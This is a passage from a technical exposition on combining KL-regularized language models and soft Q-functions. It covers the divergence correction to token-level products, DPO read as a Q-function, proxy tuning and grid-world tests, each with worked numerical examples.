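The denominator is the same for every token, so the rule is to multiply the models' next-token probabilities together and by exp(−C(sa)/β), then renormalize. The extra factor is the overlap of the models' continuations after token a. The token-level product omits this factor, so it gives too much probability to tokens after which the models disagree more than after the alternatives.

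For any set of models, optimal or not, the rule samples from the normalized product of their distributions over complete responses, because it is the chain rule applied to that product. Optimality matters only for the claim that this product maximizes the combined reward minus the KL penalty.

We can show the effect by adding a second model to the two-token example. For model 1, exp(r) was 9 for Ac, 1 for Ad and 4 for each B response. Model 2 has the values for Ac and Ad swapped. At β = 1, both models pick A with probability 5/9, but after A, model 1 picks c with probability 9/10, while model 2 picks d with probability 9/10.

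With equal weights, the token-level product also gives A probability 5/9. The combined reward is the average of the two rewards, so its exponential is √(9 × 1) = 3 for Ac and Ad, and 4 for the B responses. The optimum for the combined reward therefore gives A probability 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7, which makes B the more likely first token instead of A.

The correction accounts for the whole difference. The overlap of the continuations is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 after A and 1 after B. Multiplying 5/9 by 0.6 gives 3/9 for A, compared with 4/9 for B, and renormalizing gives 3/7 and 4/7. In terms of values, the weighted sum after A is 1.609, C(A) is 0.511, and V_w(A) is 1.099. The pessimistic bound is 0.731, because model 1's average reward after A would also be 1.099, but its KL penalty would be 0.368.

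In the earlier example from Kurennoy and colleagues, the models agree exactly about the first token, so the token normalizer there is 1 and does not reveal the problem. The overlap after B is 0.6, which lowers B's weight from 5/8 to 3/8, equal to A's.

The error is large enough here that the token-level product does worse than the unchanged reference model. On the combined reward after the KL penalty, the optimum scores 1.253, the reference model 1.242, and the product 1.220. The product scores lowest because it moves toward A, which has the lower combined reward, and incurs a KL penalty for doing so.

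Reducing β increases the error, as the next table shows for the same rewards and equal weights.

| β | Overlap after A | C(A) | Probability of A, token-level product | Probability of A, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.149 | 0.491 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 0.866 | 0.288 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.556 | 0.429 |
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 1.029 | 0.999 | 0.053 |

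At β = 0.5, the probability of A is 41/57 under the token-level product and 9/25 under the optimum. At β = 0.1, the two samplers almost always pick different first tokens. V_w(A) is 1.099 in every row because both responses after A have the same combined reward. Each model's own value of A rises as β falls, and C(A) rises by the same amount. As β approaches 0, C(A) approaches log 3 (about 1.099), so the exponent C(A)/β in the exact rule grows without bound.

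### The recursion and its general form

The probabilities in the exact rule must sum to one, and this gives a recursion for C:

C(s) = −β log Σ_a Π_i π_i(a|s)^{w_i} exp( −C(sa)/β )

The calculation starts from C(y) = 0 for a complete response and works backward. In the example, the overlap at the prompt is 5/9 × 0.6 + 4/9 × 1 = 7/9, so C(x) = 0.251. Subtracting this from the weighted sum of 1.504 gives V_w(x) = 1.253.

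If C(sa) were zero for every token a, the recursion would reduce to C(s) = −β log z(s), where z(s) is the token normalizer. So z(s) measures disagreement about the next token only, and the recursion adds the disagreement about later tokens.

Hunt and colleagues' theorem has the same form but applies to control problems in which an action can have a random outcome and future rewards can carry a discount factor γ. Writing β for the strength of their entropy bonus and s′ for the next state, the theorem is

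Q_w(s,a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(s,a) − C(s,a)

C(s,a) = −βγ E_{s′}[ log Σ_{a′} Π_i π_i(a′|s′)^{w_i} exp( −C(s′,a′)/β ) ]

The proof is by induction. It starts from the weighted sum of the Q-functions with a correction C of zero and repeatedly applies the soft Bellman update for the combined reward. Each optimal policy satisfies Q_i = V_i + β log π_i, so the weighted sum of the values V_i can move outside the logarithm. Together with the immediate reward, this sum gives the weighted sum of the Q-functions again, and the remaining logarithmic term gives the next estimate of C. The updates converge to the optimal soft Q-function, so the corrected sum does too. After n updates, the correction covers disagreement about n future actions.

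Their problem has an entropy bonus and no reference model, but the formula is the same because a shared reference cancels when the weights sum to one. For plain text without discounting (γ = 1), the next state is the prefix sa, so C(s,a) is C(sa). When a language model calls a tool with random output, the correction for the call is the average of C over the possible outputs, and the simple formula in terms of whole continuations no longer applies.

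In an earlier paper, *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) averaged the soft Q-functions of two robot skills to obtain a policy for doing both at once. They proved that the true Q-function is at most this average and at least the average minus a penalty. The penalty obeys an ordinary Bellman equation with the Rényi divergence between the two policies as the reward, so it is the largest total divergence that any choice of actions could accumulate. The exact correction instead weights each path by the product of the policies' probabilities, so paths that either policy avoids count for little.

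In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues also bounded the loss from acting on the averaged Q-function, called the bound "likely quite loose", and asked whether one could derive a correction to reduce the bias. Hunt and colleagues derived such a correction a year later. Haarnoja and colleagues also noted that deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, which makes them poor candidates for composition. Aligned language models at a positive β assign some probability to everything the reference model can write, so C is finite, but the overlap can shrink quickly, as the table shows.

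C is not easy to compute even with the formula, because it sums over all continuations, as Z(s) does, and depends on the weights. Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it from the recursion, with the weight as an extra input. Training requires the policies but not the other tasks' rewards. They warn that estimation becomes harder as the number of policies grows. For two policies, they also propose learning C only for equal weights and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This shortcut is exact if the policies are normal distributions with equal variance and the correction doesn't depend on the action. Language models don't satisfy these assumptions, but the shortcut works fairly well in the example. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4 at β = 1, it gives 0.383 for C(A), and the exact value is 0.367.

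### When the token-level product is exact

At a given prefix, the token-level product has the optimal next-token probabilities exactly when C(sa) is the same for every available token a. The factor exp(−C(sa)/β) is then constant and cancels. This always happens at the last step of a fixed-length response, because every token completes the response and leaves C = 0. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the corresponding result for control: the sum of the components' Q-functions is optimal when only one step remains, and the divergence error grows with the horizon.

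The token-level product gets the next-token distribution wrong only when C differs between the available tokens, however large C is. If the two models in the example disagreed as much after B as they do after A, the factor 0.6 would apply to both tokens, and the token-level product would give the correct distribution for the first token. The same would be true of long responses in which the models always disagreed strongly, for example about style, provided that no choice of token changed the amount of disagreement still to come.

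The condition is much stricter when responses vary in length. The end-of-sequence token completes the response, so C is zero after it. At any prefix where the response may stop, exactness requires C to be zero after every other token too, which means the models must agree about everything that could follow. If they don't, the optimum multiplies the probability of some continuing tokens by a factor below one but applies no such factor to the end-of-sequence token. The token-level product therefore makes stopping too unlikely at such a prefix.

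The condition also has a form that refers only to token normalizers. The token-level product q divides by z(s_t) at every step, so

π_w(y|x) = q(y|x) Π_t z(s_t) / exp( −C(x)/β )

The optimal probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the token-level product, multiplied by all of its token normalizers. The two distributions are therefore equal only if the normalizers multiply to the same value for every response. Zhang derives a parallel condition for his mean-based token-level targets, whose accumulated normalizers must be constant across responses.

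In the example, the token-level product gives Ac and Ad probability 5/18 each, and Bc and Bd 4/18 each. The normalizer is 1 at the prompt, 0.6 after A and 1 after B. Multiplying each sequence's probability by the normalizers along it gives 3/18 each for Ac and Ad, and 4/18 each for Bc and Bd. These sum to 7/9, and dividing by that sum gives the optimum.

Since probabilities under the optimum must sum to one, the average of the weights under q is exp(−C(x)/β). The same holds from any prefix:

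C(s) = −β log E_q[ Π_t z(s_t) | s ]

The product runs over the steps from s to the end of the response. A sampler already computes these normalizers, so it can estimate C(s) by completing the response several times with the token-level product, without access to the rewards or soft values. The same normalizers also give the KL divergence of q from the optimum, which is the mean of −Σ_t log z(s_t) under q, minus C(x)/β. In the example this is 0.284 − 0.251 = 0.032, the amount by which the token-level product's score falls short of the optimum.

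Every token normalizer is at most one, so a sampler could in principle correct the token-level product by rejection. It would draw a complete response, keep it with probability Π_t z(s_t), and otherwise draw again. In the example, it would keep seven responses out of nine. In long responses, however, small disagreements at each token can make this probability very low. If the normalizer were 0.99 at each of 500 tokens, the sampler would keep fewer than one response in 150, even though all the weights would be equal and no correction would be needed.

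Importance sampling keeps every sample and attaches the weight to it, but variation in the weights can make the approximation poor. Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the distribution being sampled. How much this matters for trained models has to be measured, and *PoEM* (2026) reports that such reweighting barely changed the combined reward in its tests.

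### Adding rewards without averaging them

The sign of the correction depends on the weights summing to one. Suppose instead that the combined reward is the plain sum r_1 + r_2, with β unchanged. Let ρ_i(z|s) = π_i(z|s)/π_ref(z|s) be the ratio of model i to the reference model on a continuation. Since exp( r_i(sz)/β ) = Z_i(s) ρ_i(z|s), the prefix partition function for the sum is

Z_12(s) = Z_1(s) Z_2(s) E_ref[ ρ_1 ρ_2 | s ]

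Each ratio has mean one under the reference model, because the probabilities of model i sum to one. The mean of their product is therefore one plus their covariance, and

V_12(s) − V_1(s) − V_2(s) = β log( 1 + Cov_ref(ρ_1, ρ_2 | s) )

The gap is zero when the ratios are uncorrelated over the reference model's continuations, for instance because the two rewards depend on features of the text that vary independently after s. If the same continuations score high on both rewards, the covariance is positive and the sum of soft values is too low. If continuations that score high on one reward score low on the other, the covariance is negative and the sum is too high.

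The covariance and the gap are negative in some variants of the example and positive in others. After A, ρ_1 is 1.8 for c and 0.2 for d, while ρ_2 is 0.2 for c and 1.8 for d. The mean product is 0.36, so the covariance is −0.64 and the gap is −1.022. If model 2 had the same reward as model 1, the mean product would be 1.64, the covariance 0.64 and the gap 0.495. Here the covariance is the variance of ρ_1, so it can't be negative. A similar effect arises when a sampler raises a single model to a power.

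The plain sum behaves differently because it is twice the average, so optimizing it at penalty strength β gives the same model as optimizing the average at β/2. V_1 and V_2 were computed at β, and a smaller β raises the best score relative to the mean reward. The gap combines this effect, which makes V_1 + V_2 too low, with the disagreement between the models, which makes it too high.

The next-token rule changes accordingly. The reference model now has to appear once in the product and not twice, so

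π_12(a|s) ∝ π_1(a|s) π_2(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) · ( 1 + Cov_ref(ρ_1, ρ_2 | sa) )

In the example, a sampler that omits the last factor picks A with probability 25/41, while the optimum picks it with probability 9/25. The optimum is the same as for the average at β = 0.5, as expected. As with averaged rewards, omitting the factor doesn't change the token probabilities at a prefix where it is equal for all available tokens, even if it is far from one.

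### A combination that does add

Exponentiated soft values add under a different way of combining rewards. Suppose the combined reward satisfies

exp( r(y)/β ) = Σ_i γ_i exp( r_i(y)/β )

with positive coefficients γ_i. Averaging over the reference model's continuations is a linear operation, so Z(s) = Σ_i γ_i Z_i(s) at every prefix, with no correction. Todorov's linearly solvable problems have this property, and Saxe and colleagues build a hierarchy of tasks on it: once an agent has solved a set of tasks, it can act optimally at once on any task whose exponentiated final reward is a suitable combination of theirs. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* proves the result for final costs and requires the component problems to share the same uncontrolled dynamics and running cost. Language models aligned with rewards on complete responses meet the corresponding conditions if they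 share a reference model and a β.

The optimal model is then a mixture of the existing models:

π(a|s) = Σ_i m_i(s) π_i(a|s), where m_i(s) = γ_i Z_i(s) / Σ_j γ_j Z_j(s)

Bhole and colleagues prove this form for a broader class of control problems. The weights depend on the prefix. After token a, m_i is multiplied by π_i(a|s)/π(a|s), which is Bayes' rule for the probability that model i is generating the response. The mixture is equivalent to drawing one model at the prompt, with probabilities m_i(x), and using it to generate the whole response.

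The combined reward here is a smooth maximum of the individual rewards. A response scores well if it does well on any one of them, whereas an average is high for a response that does reasonably well on all of them. Haarnoja and colleagues describe this as the difference between doing X or Y and doing X and Y, and argue that doing both is more useful for robot skills. Similarly, a user who wants a response to be both helpful and harmless would not get that by sampling from a helpful model half the time and a harmless model the other half.

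With γ_1 = γ_2 = 1/2 in the example, exp(r) is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for both A responses and 4 for both B responses. The optimum picks A with probability 5/9, then c or d with probability 1/2 each, which is the same distribution that the token-level product gave. In this symmetric case, multiplying the models token by token in order to maximize the average of the two rewards instead gives the optimum for their smooth maximum, under which either ending after A is good enough.

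Averaging the models' next-token probabilities with fixed weights doesn't generally produce the mixture either, though Chan and colleagues describe it as the usual way to ensemble language models. If the responses in the example continued beyond two tokens, the correct weight on model 1 after Ac would be 0.9, because c is nine times as likely to have come from model 1 as from model 2. A sampler with fixed weights would keep the weight at 0.5 and could begin a response as one model would and continue it as the other would.

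## Reading a preference-trained model as a Q-function

Many aligned models are trained from people's choices between pairs of responses, with no hand-written reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) trains a model directly on these choices. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) argues that the resulting model is a Q-function. If so, each DPO model contains soft values that a sampler can read from its probabilities, though several such models may not contain everything needed to combine them.

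### The DPO loss

DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward, and people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

If two responses have equal rewards, people would choose each one half the time. In the two-token example, Ac has reward log 9 and Ad has reward 0, so people would choose Ac nine times out of ten.

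The older procedure fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO needs only one stage, because the closed form lets it write the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the intractable term β log Z(x) cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and maximizing the probability of the recorded choices gives the loss

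L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

where the average is over the recorded comparisons. Training needs only the two models' probabilities for responses that already exist, so it involves no sampling. The loss rewards raising the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the current log-ratios put in the wrong order.

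The model's implicit reward is r̂(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). Comparisons can't determine a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt, but the log-ratio fixes it. Because π_θ(y|x) sums to one over responses, the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's responses is one, so the implicit reward has a soft value of zero at the prompt. In the example, where V(x) = 1.504, the implicit reward of the optimal model is 0.693 for Ac, −1.504 for Ad and −0.118 for the two B responses.

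This normalization can make the preferred responses less probable during DPO training, which often surprises people who use the method. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the mean of r̂ under the reference model is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever π_θ differs from π_ref. Developers often build the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, in which case the log-ratios of those responses must fall on average. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be better or worse.

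### From responses to tokens

The original derivation treats a complete response as a single action. *From r to Q* starts instead from the token-level problem, in which the state is a prefix and the action is a token, and replaces the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with sums of token rewards. Its Bellman equation is

Q̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(sa)

The tilde marks a different convention, in which Q̃ includes the reference model's log-probability. In the notation used so far, Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s). The soft value V is the same under both conventions, since β log Σ_a exp(Q̃/β) equals β log Σ_a π_ref exp(Q/β). But Q̃ − V is β log π*, whereas Q − V is β log(π*/π_ref). The paper calls β log(π*/π_ref) the advantage, although it defines the advantage as Q-value minus value, which would be β log π* with its own Q-values.

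The derivation solves the Bellman equation for the reward and substitutes V(s_t) + β log π*(a_t|s_t) for Q̃(s_t,a_t):

r(s_t,a_t) = β log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

Adding this up along a response cancels the intermediate soft values, as before. V is zero after the end-of-sequence token, so only the value at the prompt survives:

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(x) + β Σ_t log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

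Two responses to the same prompt share V(x), so it cancels when they are compared. Since V(x) is β log Z(x), this is the same cancellation as in the sequence-level derivation. The loss is also the same, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The token-level derivation therefore changes only how one interprets a DPO model.

The plain DPO loss requires both responses to run to the end. If people compared unfinished responses by the reward earned so far, the soft values at the two stopping points would remain in the formula, and the loss would be wrong.

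### Which rewards a model can represent

Lemma 1 of *From r to Q* states that, for a fixed reference model and β, token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Any table of Q-values gives a reward by the inverted Bellman equation. Two different reward tables cannot have the same Q-function. To see why, consider the first token, working backward from the ends of the responses, where the rewards differ. All rewards after that token are identical, so the soft values there are too, and the Q-values at that token must differ by exactly the difference in reward. The argument relies on responses forming a tree. Blondel and colleagues' bijection between logits and token rewards has the same form.

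That bijection implies that a language model's logits are always the optimal Q-values for some reward. (The paper samples at temperature β, so the logits equal Q̃. At the usual temperature of one, they equal Q̃/β.) This holds even for a network with random weights, and Rafailov and colleagues concede that the reward may not be well behaved. Training on preferences is supposed to make it a reward that people care about.

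Adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix doesn't change the probabilities, so raw logits determine the Q-function only up to a shift at each prefix. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) extends the Q-function reading to ordinary supervised fine-tuning and includes this unknown shift in its theorem. It then proposes using the log-sum-exp of the logits as a value function, but the log-sum-exp contains the whole shift, so differences between prefixes may mostly reflect their arbitrary shifts. Log-ratios don't have this problem, because they depend only on probabilities.

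Theorem 1 concerns log-ratios. It says that they can represent any token reward, up to a change known as potential-based reward shaping. Shaping adds Φ(sa) − Φ(s) to the reward for each token, where Φ is any function of the prefix, called the potential. Along a response the additions cancel in the same way as the soft values did. If Φ is zero at the end, every response to a prompt gains −Φ(x), so neither people's preferences nor the optimal model change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal behavior in general. For the log-ratio, the potential is the soft value itself:

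β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(sa) − V(s)

In the example, if the last token earns the whole reward, the tokens of Ac earn 0 and 2.197. Shaping by V changes these to 0.105 and 0.588. The shaped reward has a soft value of zero at every prefix because the optimal next-token probabilities sum to one. A model that used only the shaped reward for the next token would therefore already act optimally. In this sense DPO learns an advantage function, which already accounts for later rewards, so no reinforcement learning is needed afterward.

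Adding the same constant to every logit at a prefix also acts as shaping, which is why Rafailov and colleagues identify the potential with the free parameter of the softmax. But this shift changes only the Q-function and the token reward inferred from the raw logits. It doesn't change the log-ratio, whose potential is always V.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Weak-to-Strong Search* what partial sums of log-ratios mean when the reward is for the complete response. Multiplied by β, the sum from the prompt x to an unfinished prefix s is V(s) − V(x), and the sum for a complete response y is r(y) − V(x). A tuned model and its reference therefore give both a reward and a value function, up to one unknown constant per prompt, V(x).

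### Searching by likelihood

Some decoders look several tokens ahead and use a separately trained value network to score the prefixes they reach. For the KL-penalized problem, a search that starts at s_0 and looks ahead K tokens maximizes

Σ_t [ r(s_t,a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + V(s_K)

Substituting the formula above for each reward cancels V at every prefix except the first and leaves V(s_0) + β Σ_t log π*(a_t|s_t). (*From r to Q* has a minus sign before V(s_0), which makes no difference because the starting point is fixed.) Value-guided search is then the same as searching for the most probable tokens under the optimal model. Ordinary beam search does this approximately, without a value network, by keeping a few of the most probable partial responses at each step.

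Likelihood search looks for the response with the highest r(y) + β log π_ref(y). This differs from maximizing reward alone and from maximizing the KL-penalized objective, which scores a distribution over responses and is maximized by sampling from π*. If the reference model gives one response a hundredth of the probability of another, the less likely response needs a reward at least 4.6β higher for likelihood search to prefer it.

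Zhou and colleagues instead use the log-ratio to guide their search, so their score for a prefix is V(s) − V(x), without the reference term. Their decoder samples several short chunks of text from a large model, scores each extended prefix with a small tuned model and its untuned version, and keeps the best few. They argue that this makes beam search less short-sighted than usual, since the score of an unfinished response accounts for what can follow. But that score is based on what can follow under the small models, and they note that the large model's search may not attain that value.

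### Why exact Q-functions still do not combine

If each of several models is exactly optimal for its own reward, its log-ratios give its soft advantages exactly. But a weighted sum of these log-ratios only reproduces the token-level product, which uses Σ_i w_i V_i(sa) instead of V_w(sa), the soft value of the combined reward. Reading the models as Q-functions makes the quantities in the product easier to interpret but doesn't supply the missing divergence correction.

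In the example with two opposed models, each model's log-ratio for the token A is 0.105, so both Q-functions favor A. But the Q-function of the averaged reward disfavors A, with an optimal log-ratio of log(6/7), or −0.154. This result can't be computed from the two models' Q-values at the prompt alone. Giving model 2 the same reward as model 1 would leave those Q-values unchanged, but it would change what model 2 does after A and so raise the optimal probability of A from 3/7 to 5/9.

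For complete responses, however, the weighted log-ratios add up to r_w(y) minus a constant. The sum is −0.405 for both A responses and −0.118 for both B responses. The models therefore contain the full combined reward, and a decoder can rank complete responses by it without correction. Turning this reward into a Q-function for incomplete responses requires a new sum over continuations.

Proxy tuning has a similar problem even with a single reward. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, steer a large untuned model by adding, at each token, a small tuned model's logits and subtracting those of the same small model before tuning. Arbitrary shifts in the logits don't matter, since the softmax removes them. Write π_L for the large model, and V_S for soft values that average over the small untuned model's continuations. If the small tuned model is optimal, the sampler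 is

π(a|s) ∝ π_L(a|s) exp( (V_S(sa) − V_S(s))/β )

Rafailov and colleagues describe proxy tuning as adding the small model's advantage to the large model, which connects it to methods that train a separate critic to guide decoding. But the optimum for the large model would use V_L(sa), which averages exp(r/β) over the large model's continuations. The exact optimum multiplies the proxy-tuned probability of each token by Z_L(sa)/Z_S(sa) before renormalizing. Proxy tuning multiplies the probabilities from the large model, the tuned small model and the untuned small model, with exponents 1, 1 and −1. The exponents sum to one, but Hölder's inequality no longer applies because one is negative, so the error can have either sign.

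Suppose a response to a math problem can open with either a derivation or a guess, and both are equally likely under the large model. The small untuned model would complete the derivation correctly 1 percent of the time, and the large model 60 percent. The guess is right 20 percent of the time for both models. With a reward of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, each Z is almost exactly the probability of success. Proxy tuning would choose the derivation with probability 1/21, while the optimum for the large model is 3/4. These probabilities differ because the small model's advantage is based on how often the small model would finish each opening correctly.

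Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that proxy tuning works well in practice. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, it closed 88 percent of the average gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its directly tuned chat version. It closed about 97 percent of the gap on open-ended instructions, but on grade-school math problems it raised accuracy from 9.6 to only 32.0 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for the chat model. The math result may be weaker because a small model's values are a poor guide to derivations that a larger model could finish, or the small model may simply have learned less from its tuning.

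### What the reading assumes

The equation relating log-ratios to differences of soft values holds exactly for the optimal model of a given reward. Concluding that a trained DPO model contains the soft values of people's actual preferences also requires assuming that training found that optimum. This requires both a model that can represent any distribution over responses and comparisons that provide enough information about all responses.

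*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the first condition. It proves that when a model can't represent the true reward as a log-ratio, DPO finds the closest reward the model can represent, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets θ close to 1/β to match the difference in their rewards. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward. At β = 10, the expected reward falls from 2.00 to about 1.97. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the example already assumes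 unlimited comparisons without errors. Maximizing the penalized reward directly would make θ negative.

This toy model shows that the implicit reward can depend on which comparisons were collected, even when all of them are correct. A real language model has billions of parameters, so the example shows only that the failure is possible.

Incomplete coverage of the responses is a separate problem, and it arises even for a model that can represent any distribution. The DPO loss doesn't directly measure the KL divergence. It depends only on the probabilities of the recorded responses, not on where the rest of the probability goes, so comparisons within one branch don't determine the value of that branch. Suppose the data in the two-token example compare only Ac and Ad. Any model that follows A with c nine times as often as with d fits them perfectly, whatever probability it gives to A. A model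 that starts with A only 1 percent of the time would imply V(A) − V(x) = −3.91, whereas the true value is 0.105.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal model. Global coverage requires a fixed bound on the ratio of any candidate model's probability for a response to the reference model's. Without it, a DPO model can end up infinitely far from the reference in KL divergence, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning needs weaker coverage because it samples from the current model and can measure the penalty on those samples. They also find that generalization between similar responses can help DPO raise the probability of good responses that nobody compared. Parameter sharing, which causes trouble in Gopalan and colleagues' example, may therefore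 be what makes DPO usable with incomplete data.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, make the most direct objection to reading values from individual tokens. Training constrains only the total log-ratio of a complete response, so they call the credit assigned to its parts "weakly identified". Suppose training fixes the total for Ac at 0.693. The optimal model chooses A with probability 5/9 and then c with probability 0.9. A model with these two probabilities swapped gives Ac the same total but assigns 0.588 of it to A and 0.105 to c, instead of the reverse. Ad has probability 0.06 under the optimal model and 0.40 under the other, so data about Ad could distinguish the models. With long responses, however, most of the alternatives at each token never appear in the data. Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it at every prefix, using whether the response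 eventually succeeded as the label.

The defenders' best reply is an identity that needs no optimality at all. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, take any model π_θ and define the reward as its own log-ratio on complete responses, r̂. Then, for every prefix s,

β log( π_θ(s|x)/π_ref(s|x) ) = β log E_ref[ exp(r̂/β) | s ]

The proof is to average exp(r̂/β), which equals π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over the reference model's continuations z of a prefix s. This cancels π_ref(z|s), and the probabilities π_θ(z|s) sum to one, which leaves only the ratio for the prefix s. The proof requires only that the reference model give nonzero probability to every response π_θ can produce. The partial sums are therefore exact soft values of the implicit reward, regardless of the loss used to train the model or how well training went. Yuan and colleagues present this as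 a generalization of the 2024 result for DPO, and use it to score the steps of a solution with a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether the reward is accurate. The swapped model above also satisfies the identity, but for a reward that overrates Ad. A prefix value is an average over everything the reference model might write next, including text that no one compared, and the exponential gives the most weight to the responses that r̂ rates highest. Overrating a few unseen continuations can therefore distort a prefix's value even if r̂ ranks all the recorded pairs correctly. *From r to Q* makes much the same point, that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

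Even a model that ranks answers perfectly may provide little signal early in a response. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) that a log-ratio can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the model's chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the tuned model still almost always fails. A first token that doubled the reference model's chance of success would have a soft advantage of only about 0.000015, which small errors in the trained probabilities could easily hide.

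## Tests on problems small enough to solve exactly

When a problem has only a few states or a few thousand possible responses, a computer can solve the soft Bellman equation exactly. Experimenters then know the true soft values, so they can separate the error caused by a combination rule from the error caused by imperfect training. Other problems are too large for an exact solution but simple enough that the best behavior is obvious.

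### Grid worlds where summed values fail

Hunt and colleagues tested their correction on an 8-by-8 grid. An agent moves diagonally without end and collects the reward of each square it visits. It first learns a separate policy for each of several rewards, then must act on the equal-weight average of two of them without training on that average. They measured regret, which is how far the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one.

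They compared three rules on the grid: the weighted sum of the Q-values, the same sum with the divergence correction, and generalized policy improvement, which values each action as if a single existing policy took over afterward. For larger problems, they added a fourth method, a Q-function that takes the weight as an input and is trained directly on the combined rewards.

In one pair of tasks, the rewards pull the agent left and right, so it can't collect both. An agent using summed values failed to commit to either direction, while one using policy improvement did well because the optimal policy resembles one of the existing policies. In another pair, the rewards pull left and up, so the agent can pursue both. The agent using summed values did well there, but the one using policy improvement often neglected one of the rewards.

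Both rules failed on a pair of tasks that Hunt and colleagues call "tricky". In one corner, some squares give a reward of 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, and others do the reverse. In the opposite corner, squares give 0.75 for both. The averaged reward is 0.5 in the first corner and 0.75 in the second, but each task's highest reward is in the first. Only the corrected values led the agent to the second corner, and they also gave optimal policies for the other two pairs.

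The same conflict can arise in a two-token response. Suppose that after first token A, one ending scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and the other ending scores the reverse. After B, every ending scores 0.75 on both. The reference model gives each token probability 1/2, and β = 0.1. Each reward's soft value is then 0.93 after A and 0.75 after B, so the token-level product gives A probability 0.86. The averaged reward is 0.5 for both endings after A, so the optimum gives A probability only 0.08. The correction C(A) is 0.43. With β above about 0.41, the product would also favor B, because the KL penalty for steering toward the better ending after A would be too large.

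Hunt and colleagues also found that their results depended on the strength of the entropy bonus. When it was too small, the base policies often learned only one way to earn their reward, and all the rules behaved alike. Too large a bonus made the policies too random to do well.

They then built similar conflicts into simulated bodies: a point moving in a plane, a jointed arm, a jumping ball, and a four-legged "ant". The table summarizes the results.

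| Problem | Summed values | Policy improvement | Divergence correction | Conditional Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, left and right | poor | good | optimal | not tested |
| Grid, left and up | good | inconsistent | optimal | not tested |
| Grid, tricky | poor | poor | optimal | not tested |
| Point, tricky | poor | worse than correction | good | good |
| Arm, tricky | poor | poor | best | reaches shared target |
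| Jumping ball, tricky | poor | good | good | good |
| Ant, tricky | poor | good | good | poor |
| Ant, incompatible goals | poor | good | good | slightly worse |

The moving point shows why policy improvement can fail. From the center, both base policies prefer to move down and left, away from the shared square. Policy improvement undervalues a step toward that square because either base policy would then turn back. It would succeed in the two-token version, where the agent can't undo B. A long response is more like the grid if many token choices in a row must lead toward an ending that neither model would choose by itself.

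Hunt and colleagues designed the tricky tasks to make summing fail, so the results don't indicate how often it fails on ordinary combinations of rewards. Ordinary exploration also wasn't enough for the correction on the arm and jumping ball tasks, so they trained an extra policy to reach the shared target and added its experience to the training data. A correction for language models could face the same difficulty if good compromise responses are rare under every existing model.

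### What the correction costs

C depends on the weights, so Hunt and colleagues drew weights at random during training. They also needed one correction network for each pair of policies. Ten rewards would need 45 networks, which would still cover only combinations of two rewards at a time. For combinations of many policies, Hunt and colleagues suggest that policy improvement may be more practical.

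The shortcut of learning C only for equal weights worked almost as well as the full correction, except for the moving point. There, taking the larger of the shortcut's value and the policy-improvement value, which is a lower bound, restored good performance. The conditional Q-function avoids C altogether, but training it requires observing both rewards on every step.

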